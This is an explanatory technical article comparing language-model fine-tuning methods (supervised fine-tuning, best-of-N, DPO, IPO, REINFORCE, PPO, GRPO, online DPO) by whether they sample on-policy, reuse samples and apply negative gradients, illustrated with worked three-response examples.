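# How language-model fine-tuning methods differ in sampling, sample reuse and negative gradients

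## What does fine-tuning change, and what are the three choices?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but gives developers little control over how it answers, so they fine-tune it to follow instructions, avoid harmful text, or solve mathematical and programming problems correctly. Fine-tuning methods include supervised fine-tuning, best-of-N, direct preference optimization (DPO), REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts such methods by three choices: whether a method trains on fresh responses from the current model, whether it uses a response for more than one update, and whether it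 lowers the probability of some responses.

### The model as a policy

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

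The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$ are the response's tokens in order. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.36$. Small changes compound over long responses. If training multiplies every token's probability by 1.01, a response of 200 tokens becomes about seven times as likely.

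In reinforcement learning (RL), where a system improves by acting and receiving rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy in this sense. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. For most purposes below, it is simpler to treat the complete response as one action, because the reward usually arrives only at the end. Fine-tuning changes the policy, which here means the probabilities of responses. These must add up to one, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely.

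### Demonstrations, comparisons and checks

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with responses worth imitating, which people or a stronger model have written, and raises the probability of those responses. Researchers measure how far a model drifts during a fine-tuning stage by comparing it with the reference policy, which is the model before that stage. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model serves as the reference policy for the next stage.

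People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note. A preference pair holds two responses to one prompt and a mark for the preferred one. To turn such pairs into a numerical reward, researchers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r$. If two responses have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance of a person preferring the first is

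$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A lead of one unit of reward gives a 73 per cent chance of preference, and a lead of two units gives 88 per cent.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often build it by adding a layer that outputs a single number to the supervised model. They train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged. Preference data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The labels are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez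 and Buckley, 2022) cites two prominent projects in which annotators agreed with each other in only 68 and 72 per cent of cases.

When answers are either right or wrong, a verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier is a program or rule that checks a response, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. It typically returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

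### The objective and its optimum

Maximising the reward alone would be a poor goal. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on the few that tie for it, so the model would lose its variety even if the reward function were perfect. A learned reward model's scores are also reliable only for responses similar to those in its training data.

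The usual remedy is a penalty on distance from the reference policy. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It depends on their order. If $p$ often produces a response that $q$ almost rules out, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is large, while $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ may stay small. The KL-regularised objective for a prompt $x$ is

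$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over responses from the policy, and $\beta > 0$ sets the price of drift. The policy that maximises $J$ has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

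The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the maximum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and substitute it into the objective. The reference policy cancels, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to bringing the policy close to a fixed target, $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this target as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or a verifier, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains.

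A small example shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only C is correct, so it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

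A smaller penalty moves more probability to C. A stays twice as likely as B, up to rounding, because both get the same reward.

### One update for all methods

For a real model nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Training approaches it, or some other target, in small steps. Nearly every method in this family builds its steps from the same piece:

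$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest, and the step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. The coefficient $c$ depends on how the method rates the response. The update raises the response's probability when $c$ is positive and lowers it when $c$ is negative, and a larger magnitude makes the change larger. In practice, each step averages the update over many responses.

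In supervised fine-tuning $c$ is 1 for every response in the dataset. For RL the coefficient follows from the expected reward itself. Differentiating $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$ gives a sum over all responses, which is again too long to compute. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ turns that sum into an average over the policy's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

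*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats this step as the origin of the line of methods that begins with REINFORCE. A trainer can sample some responses, score them, and use each score as the coefficient. The KL penalty also acts through the coefficient, because subtracting $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward lowers the coefficient of any response that has become more likely than it was under the reference policy.

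More than one group has compared methods through this shared form. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) described supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO each by a data source, a reward function, and an algorithm that converts the reward into a "gradient coefficient". *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) proposed a similar expression for supervised fine-tuning and RL, with an extra factor that can switch off an update to keep training stable.

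### Why sort methods by three choices

By 2024, researchers had published conflicting results on whether fine-tuning needed RL. Rafailov and colleagues had reported that DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without sampling from the model during training, did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Other results suggested that RL on fresh samples was important for good performance, while others suggested that supervised training on preferred responses was enough. Tajwar and colleagues observed that these methods would in theory reach the same optimal policy with unlimited computation and data covering all responses. Real training has neither, so the choice of method can affect the result.

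Comparing the performance of two named methods reveals little about why one does better. PPO samples new responses and scores them with a reward model, while DPO does neither, and their loss functions also differ. Any of these differences could explain why one outperforms the other. Classifying methods by their separate choices makes it possible to vary one choice and hold the others fixed.

A method samples on-policy if each response $y$ in its update comes from the current policy. A response from an older version of the model, or from another source, is off-policy.

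A method reuses samples if it makes more than one gradient update on the same sampled response. Reuse makes samples stale, because the model has changed by the second update, but samples can also go stale without reuse. Suppose a trainer draws 256 responses and works through them in four batches of 64. Each response is used for only one update, but by the time the trainer reaches the last batch, the model has been updated three times since those responses were sampled. Tajwar and colleagues separately varied the number of responses per round and the number of passes over them to separate the effects of staleness and reuse.

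A negative gradient is an update term with a negative coefficient $c$, so training explicitly lowers the probability of a given response. DPO has one for the dispreferred response in each pair. In RL, subtracting a baseline from the reward gives a negative coefficient to responses that score below the baseline. The difference between reward and baseline, which some methods also rescale, is called the advantage.

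"Off-policy" is easy to confuse with "offline". An offline method trains on a fixed dataset and draws no new responses during training, whereas "off-policy" describes where a particular sample came from. Zhao and colleagues keep the two terms separate. A run that keeps generating responses but also trains on some from an hour ago is online, with partly off-policy data. An offline method can also begin with on-policy data. A DPO dataset often consists of pairs generated by the reference policy, and training starts from that policy, so the responses are on-policy at the first update and become off-policy as the model changes. Usage varies, and *DeepSeekMath* uses "online" and "offline" for the origin of samples. Tajwar and colleagues class on-policy preference training as a kind of offline RL because a reward model built from a fixed dataset, rather than a person, scores the new responses.

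### What one update does to three responses

In the three-response example, let each response $y$ (A, B or C) have its own independently adjustable number, a logit $z_y$, so that its probability is $p(y) = e^{z_y} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Then $\log p(y) = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its derivative is $1 - p(y)$ with respect to $z_y$ and $-p(k)$ with respect to any other logit $z_k$. The gradient is therefore the indicator of $y$ (a vector with 1 in the place of $y$ and 0 elsewhere) minus the vector of probabilities.

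| Sampled response | Probability | Change to logit A | Change to logit B | Change to logit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

The table gives the changes for $c = 1$ and $\eta = 1$. A positive update on C also lowers the logits of A and B, so an update can push other responses down without a negative coefficient. The term "negative gradient" refers only to updates with a negative coefficient. Unlike in this toy model, responses in a real model share parameters, so an update on one response can raise or lower others in ways that a table of separate logits doesn't show.

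Now weight each row by its probability and add. The column for A gives 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0, and the other two columns also come to zero. Shen and colleagues give the general proof, which takes one line and applies to any policy:

$$\sum_y p(y)\, \nabla \log p(y) = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A baseline therefore leaves the expected on-policy update unchanged, provided it does not depend on the sampled response. With the bare reward as coefficient, only C produces an update, and the average change is 0.1 × (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9) = (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09). With a baseline of 0.1, the policy's own success rate, C has a coefficient of 0.9, while A and B have −0.1 each. The three contributions still add up to (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09). Applying this change once raises the probability of C from 0.10 to about 0.113. The probability of B also rises very slightly,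 because its logit falls by less than A's.

The baseline does change the individual updates. Without it, nine samples in ten produce no update, and the tenth produces a large one. The baseline makes every sample contribute and lowers the variance of a single-sample update, summed over the three logits, from 0.113 to 0.094. This noise reduction is the usual reason for using a baseline. On fresh samples, the negative coefficients that a baseline introduces therefore reduce noise without changing the average direction of learning.

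This result depends on sampling from the current policy. The proof weights each gradient by the probability that the current policy assigns to the response. An older policy produces responses in different proportions, so their gradients need not average to zero. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* that the baseline can then contribute to the expected update and so change the course of training.

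## How do the common methods differ on the three choices?

Tajwar and colleagues wrote one training loop with adjustable settings that covers the methods in their comparison:

1. Take a set of prompts and obtain one or more responses to each, either by sampling from the current policy or by reading them from a fixed dataset.
2. If the method uses rewards, score the responses with a reward model.
3. Divide the responses into minibatches and make one gradient update on each. Pass over the whole set $T$ times.
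4. Go back to step 1.

Each method is defined by where its responses come from, how many times it trains on them, and how it sets the coefficient $c$ in the shared update. The corresponding loss term is $-c \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, with a minus sign because training minimises the loss.

### Supervised training on preferred responses

The simplest way to use preference pairs is to discard the dispreferred response in each. Tajwar and colleagues include this method under the name Pref-FT. Its loss is

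$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pref-FT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses gives each response a coefficient of 1, so a mediocre answer that beat a worse one counts as much as an excellent answer. The method needs no reward model and draws no samples.

### Best-of-N and reward-weighted regression

"Best-of-N" can refer to a way of answering or a way of training. To answer a prompt with best-of-N, the model generates $N$ responses, a reward model or verifier scores them, and the user receives the best. In the running example, where the policy gives the correct response C a probability of 0.1, best-of-4 returns C with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$. Each answer takes four generations, and because the model's weights don't change, a single response still has a 0.1 probability of being C.

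As a way of training, the winner becomes a target for supervised learning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BoN}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x), \qquad y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{y_i} r(x, y_i)$$

In the offline version, the trainer samples $N$ responses per prompt from the reference policy once, keeps the winners, and fine-tunes on that fixed set. The coefficient is 1 for winners and 0 for the other responses. If training on best-of-4 winners reproduced their distribution exactly, the new policy would give C with probability 0.34 in a single draw.

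Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps every sample and gives it a weight that grows with its reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}} = -\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

RWR's coefficients are all positive, so training pushes up the probability of even a poor response, though less strongly than that of a good one. When the samples come from the reference policy, the policy that minimises the average loss is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$, which is the target $\pi^*$ of the KL-regularised objective. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are about 7.4 for C and 1 for A and B, and the minimising policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45, as in the earlier table. With a much smaller $\beta$, RWR is close to training on winners alone. In their toy experiments, Tajwar and colleagues usually set $\beta$ to 0.1 and rescaled the rewards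 to zero mean and unit variance, so a response one standard deviation above the mean weighs about 22,000 times as much as an average one.

Both methods have online forms, such as RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) and ReST (reinforced self-training), which repeat the sampling. They draw several responses per prompt from the current policy, filter or weight them by reward, run supervised updates on the result, and then discard the samples and draw new ones. Tajwar and colleagues count them as reusing samples because the trainer usually makes several updates before sampling again. The coefficients are never negative.

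Sampling again from the updated policy in each round lets the policy move further. Suppose again that training reproduces the winners' distribution exactly in each round. Offline best-of-4 raises the probability of C to 0.34 and stops there, because its dataset reflects the reference policy. In the online form, the second round starts from 0.34 and reaches $1 - 0.66^4 \approx 0.81$, and the third exceeds 0.99. *DeepSeekMath* makes the same distinction between rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains on correct answers sampled from the supervised model, and an online version that samples them from the current policy.

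### DPO and IPO

DPO avoids training a separate reward model by expressing the reward through the policy. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy solved for the reward, $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. The term with $Z$ cancels in the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training leaves a loss on preference pairs. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has shifted the log-probability gap between the two responses:

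$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

The trainer computes the probabilities of both responses under the current and reference policies, forms $\Delta$, and updates. Differentiating the loss gives a coefficient of $+\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ for the preferred response and $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ for the dispreferred one. At the start $\Delta = 0$, so the coefficients are $\pm\beta/2$. They shrink as $\Delta$ grows, falling to about a quarter of their initial size when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 2, but they never reach zero or change sign.

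Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau$ sets a target of $1/(2\tau)$ for the gap $\Delta$. The coefficients are $\pm(1/\tau - 2\Delta)$, which start at $\pm 1/\tau$ and fall to zero when the gap reaches the target. If the gap exceeds the target, the coefficients change sign, and training lowers the preferred response's probability and raises the dispreferred response's until the gap returns to the target. Tajwar and colleagues used $\tau = 0.05$ in their toy problem, which gives a target gap of 10 in log-probability, a 22,000-fold change in the ratio of the two probabilities.

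Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that the DPO loss does not depend on how the responses were generated, so a trainer can apply it to text from any model. They also note that no theorem guarantees that lowering the loss raises expected reward. DPO compares each response only with the other one in its pair, so if both are wrong, training still favors the one the annotator preferred.

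### REINFORCE and PPO

REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the expected reward from the policy's own samples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REINFORCE}} = -\bar r(x,y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

The trainer samples a batch of responses and scores them. It then subtracts the batch mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get $\bar r$, makes one update, and discards the batch. Because the batch mean is the baseline, some responses get positive coefficients and others get negative ones.

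PPO lets the trainer make several updates on each batch. It corrects for the change in the policy through the importance ratio, which trainers usually compute token by token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} = -\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ generated the sample, $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $A_t$ is the advantage. Clipping removes a token's gradient once its ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ in the direction that the update favours. A PPO round has five steps:

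1. Sample responses from the current policy and record their probabilities.
2. Score each response and subtract a KL penalty at every token.
3. Estimate the advantage of each token with a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come.
4. Make one or more passes over the batch with the clipped loss, and train the value model alongside.
5. Discard the batch and sample again.

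On the first update $\rho_t = 1$, and the gradient is $A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, where the advantage $A_t$ determines the sign. The value model takes a lot of memory and compute because, as *DeepSeekMath* notes, it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, since the reward model usually scores only the end of a response while the value model must make a prediction at every token.

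### GRPO and online DPO

Tajwar and colleagues' table does not include two methods that later became common. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but drops the value model. The trainer samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

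Every token in response $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of part of the reward. If one of eight sampled responses has reward 1 and the other seven have reward 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

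According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt than PPO because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt. The advantage formula varies between implementations. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) first gives the advantage as the difference from the group mean, then adds division by the standard deviation. Lanchantin and colleagues use only the difference, and they omit the division by response length in the original loss because it can bias training.

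The earlier proof about baselines required a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response, but the group mean includes that response's own reward. If the update uses the plain difference between the reward and the group mean, the average update on fresh samples keeps its direction and is multiplied by $1 - 1/G$, a reduction of about 2 per cent for a group of 64.

Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses that the current policy has just generated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure: generate $K$ responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, update with the DPO loss, and repeat with new responses. The coefficients have the same signs as in offline DPO. Unlike offline DPO, the method needs a reward model or verifier. It does not need a value model.

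Methods differ in how they build the pairs. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues draw one response at random from the correct ones and one from the incorrect ones, and skip a prompt if its responses are all correct or all incorrect. *LaViDa-R1* (2026) ranks the responses and pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, so the update uses more of the samples.

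### The classification

The table below follows Tajwar and colleagues for the methods they classified. The last two rows are additions.

| Method | Fresh samples from the current policy | More than one update per sample | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-FT, Binary FeedMe (another supervised method) | no | not applicable | no |
| Offline best-of-N, offline RWR | no | not applicable | no |
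| DPO, IPO | no | not applicable | yes |
| Online best-of-N, online RWR, ReST | yes | yes | no |
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| GRPO (added) | yes | optional | yes |
| Online DPO (added) | yes | optional | yes |

Sample reuse is marked "not applicable" for offline methods because Tajwar and colleagues define it only for samples that the policy generated during training. Offline methods can still train on the same response many times. In the toy experiments on negative gradients, for example, each offline method took 100 gradient steps on one fixed dataset.

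### One step on the running example

The three-response example allows a direct comparison of updates. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, only C earns a reward of 1, and training starts at the reference policy. These are the changes to the logits, up to the step size:

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on C | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Training on best-of-4 winners, average | −0.16 | −0.08 | +0.24 |
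| REINFORCE, average | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| GRPO with very large groups, average | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| DPO on the pair "C over A" | −β/2 | 0 | +β/2 |
| Online DPO on two fresh samples, average | −0.06β | −0.03β | +0.09β |

The DPO row comes from subtracting the gradient for A from the gradient for C:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big[(-0.6, -0.3, +0.9) - (+0.4, -0.3, -0.1)\big] = \frac{\beta}{2}(-1, 0, +1)$$

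The probabilities cancel, so the size of this step does not depend on how likely either response was. The best-of-4 row holds if the trainer breaks ties at random. The GRPO row is the REINFORCE row divided by 0.3, the standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

In every row except offline DPO, the logits of A, B and C change in the ratio −2 : −1 : +3. On this first step, supervised training on C, best-of-4 training, REINFORCE and GRPO therefore differ on average only in the size of the update. DPO on "C over A" changes the logits in a different direction because its negative gradient lowers A's logit and leaves B's unchanged. For a small step, B, which is also wrong, gains half of the probability that A loses, compared with only an eighth under supervised training on C.

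REINFORCE's average step is a tenth of the supervised one because the policy must produce C before training can reinforce it, and it does so with probability one in ten. In supervised training, C is supplied. A constant factor such as $\beta/2$ matters little, since the trainer can choose a larger step size. But the probability of success differs between prompts and changes during training, so no single step size can make up for it.

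The effect becomes severe when success is rare. If a prompt has only two possible responses and the policy produces the correct one 1 time in 1,000, raising that probability to one half with a step size of 0.1 takes about 5,000 steps with average REINFORCE updates and about 40 with supervised updates on the correct response. Real REINFORCE training is also noisy, because 94 per cent of batches of 64 samples would initially contain no correct response. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the slowdown. With very large groups, its average step shrinks roughly with the square root of the success probability instead of with the probability itself, though a group with no successes still produces no learning signal.

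The online DPO row shows how much DPO's larger update depends on the supplied pair. Two fresh samples are C and A with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, and C and B with probability 0.06. In all other cases, the two samples earn equal rewards and the trainer skips them. Averaged over all these cases, the DPO step is exactly $\beta$ times the REINFORCE update. The update again depends on the probability of the good response, because the policy has to sample that response itself. Sampling more than two responses per prompt makes a usable pair more likely.

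The same factor can appear even with supplied responses. The shared formula in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* multiplies the gradient of the response's probability, $\nabla \pi_\theta$, by an advantage and divides it by some probability. For supervised fine-tuning, it divides by the current probability, which gives $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. For SRFT, which mixes supplied responses with the model's own, it divides by 1 on the supplied ones. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, this multiplies a supplied response's coefficient by the response's current probability. In the running example, it would reduce the update on a demonstration of C to a tenth of its size.

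### Where yes-or-no labels mislead

The "yes" for negative gradients in the REINFORCE row depends on how the trainer processes the rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, wrong responses have a coefficient of 0 and correct ones a coefficient of 1. No update then pushes down the probability of a sampled response, and the method is the same as supervised training on the policy's own correct answers if the trainer makes one update per sample. If the trainer records failures as −1 instead of 0, every wrong response has a negative coefficient, even though the task and the ranking of responses are unchanged. This change doubles the reward and subtracts a constant, which on fresh samples only doubles the average update.

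Sample reuse is also a setting. Tajwar and colleagues define PPO as making one or more updates per sample. With only one update on a fresh batch, the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath*'s GRPO procedure has a setting for the number of updates on each batch, but the experiments used a single update after each round of sampling. Readers can therefore tell whether a particular run reused its samples only from its training configuration, because a table entry for "PPO" or "GRPO" describes what the algorithm permits.

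The greatest variation is in what counts as on-policy. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) classes DPO as off-policy because it learns from a static dataset, and GRPO as on-policy because it keeps sampling from the current policy. That fits the standard versions of both methods, but Tajwar and colleagues also ran DPO on newly sampled pairs, and *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested GRPO with 1,024 updates after each round of sampling, so the last updates in a round used responses from a model about a thousand updates old. A DPO run that samples new pairs at every step is far closer to on-policy than that GRPO run.

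Lanchantin and colleagues treated online training as a matter of degree, measured by $s$, the number of updates between successive copies of the current weights into the model that generates responses. Fully online training has $s = 1$, offline training has $s = \infty$, and they also tried 5, 10 and 100. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. On the Math500 set of mathematics problems, offline DPO answered 53.7 per cent correctly, DPO with $s = 100$ answered 58.9 per cent correctly, and fully online DPO and GRPO both scored between 58 and 59 per cent. The standard errors were between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the results do not show a difference between $s = 100$ and fully online training. A strict online-or-offline label would group the $s = 100$ run with offline DPO, which it clearly outperformed.

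Researchers also define "on-policy" differently. *BPO* (2024) calls a method "on-policy" only if it consistently trains on samples from the current policy, and "online" if it uses samples from intermediate versions of the model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts pairs from "a recent checkpoint" as on-policy. DPO with $s = 10$ is online but off-policy under the stricter definition, and could be on-policy under the looser one.

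The term "online DPO" leaves open both how often the trainer samples and whether the reference model changes. In *Humanline* (2025), the trainer samples once per round instead of at every step, and at the start of each round replaces both the policy and the reference model with the latest checkpoint. Resetting the reference returns $\Delta$ to zero, so the DPO coefficients return to $\pm\beta/2$ and the penalty measures drift from a new starting point. Lanchantin and colleagues instead allow either a fixed reference or one that changes with the generating model. *Humanline* defends sampling less often partly by claiming that sampling at every step gives worse results. The results of Lanchantin and colleagues offer little support for that claim, since their fully online and semi-online runs performed similarly, but sampling less often still saves computation.

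Some papers present one method as a special case of another. *S-GRPO* (2026) derives the supervised loss from GRPO by using a single demonstration with a reward of 1, removing the KL term and approximating the ratio near the old policy. The derivation has to use the raw reward instead of the group-relative advantage, because a group of one always has an advantage of zero. It also replaces a sample from the policy with a supplied response. The two gradients have the same form, but these substitutions change two of the three choices by altering where the response comes from and whether any coefficient can be negative.

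A DPO update fits this common form in that it is a weighted sum of log-probability gradients, which is enough for comparing the signs and sizes of updates. In general, though, its weights do not make the sum an estimate of the gradient of expected reward. *LaViDa-R1* correctly writes online DPO as a policy gradient with special weights, alongside GRPO, supervised fine-tuning and training on best-of-N winners. Shen and colleagues are also right to place DPO outside the policy-gradient family, because it replaces the objective of expected reward with one based on preferences. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) observes that the shared formula in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* omits DPO.

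### Sorting methods by the source of their responses

In their 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues divide methods mainly by the source of the responses, without considering reuse or negative gradients in that division. Supervised fine-tuning and offline preference optimisation are off-policy because the responses come from outside the current model. Responses replayed from earlier versions of the model are also off-policy. RL with a reward model or verifier is on-policy, and online preference optimisation falls in between. Distillation, or training on guidance from a teacher model, can be either, depending on whether the teacher or the student writes the responses. The survey uses the form of the training signal, such as target tokens, preferences or rewards, as a secondary description.

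They argue for this order by considering the situations in which a model learns. A model writes a response token by token, and each token becomes part of the text it must continue from. If it trains only on supplied responses, it practises continuing from good text and may never learn to recover from its own mistakes. Training on its own responses exposes those mistakes, but there is little to reinforce if the model almost never produces a good response. The slow start of REINFORCE is one example of this problem.

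The survey's division and Tajwar and colleagues' classification agree on most individual methods but group them differently. The survey counts both Pref-FT and DPO as off-policy, although only DPO has a negative gradient. It places both REINFORCE and repeated training on filtered samples on or near the on-policy side, although only REINFORCE has a negative gradient. The survey's main division therefore can't explain differences in results within either pair.

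Zhao and colleagues add a distinction that the three choices lack, between support expansion and policy reshaping. A behaviour belongs to the model's "effective support" if its frequency is at least some threshold $\epsilon$. Support expansion makes new behaviours reachable by raising their frequency to the threshold, and policy reshaping moves probability among behaviours already in the support. The distinction helps explain why a model can learn things from a stronger model's demonstrations that it cannot learn from its own samples.

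The label can depend heavily on the threshold $\epsilon$. In the running example, if each complete response counts as one action, training might raise the probability of C from 0.10 to 0.45. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, this change is reshaping because C was already in the support, but with $\epsilon = 0.2$ it is expansion. Zhao and colleagues describe their categories as dominant tendencies that depend on context, and say mixed cases are common.

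## When does training on the model's own fresh samples help?

On-policy sampling is slow because the model must generate new responses throughout training. Tajwar and colleagues tested when it is worthwhile by varying the age of the samples at each update. They kept the minibatch size $M$ fixed and changed $B$, the number of responses drawn per round. A larger $B$ means more updates between rounds of sampling. With $M = 64$, the responses are always fresh at $B = 64$ but 1.5 updates old on average at $B = 256$. The trainer uses each response once in both cases, so two runs with the same number of updates use the same number of responses and differ only in how old those responses are.

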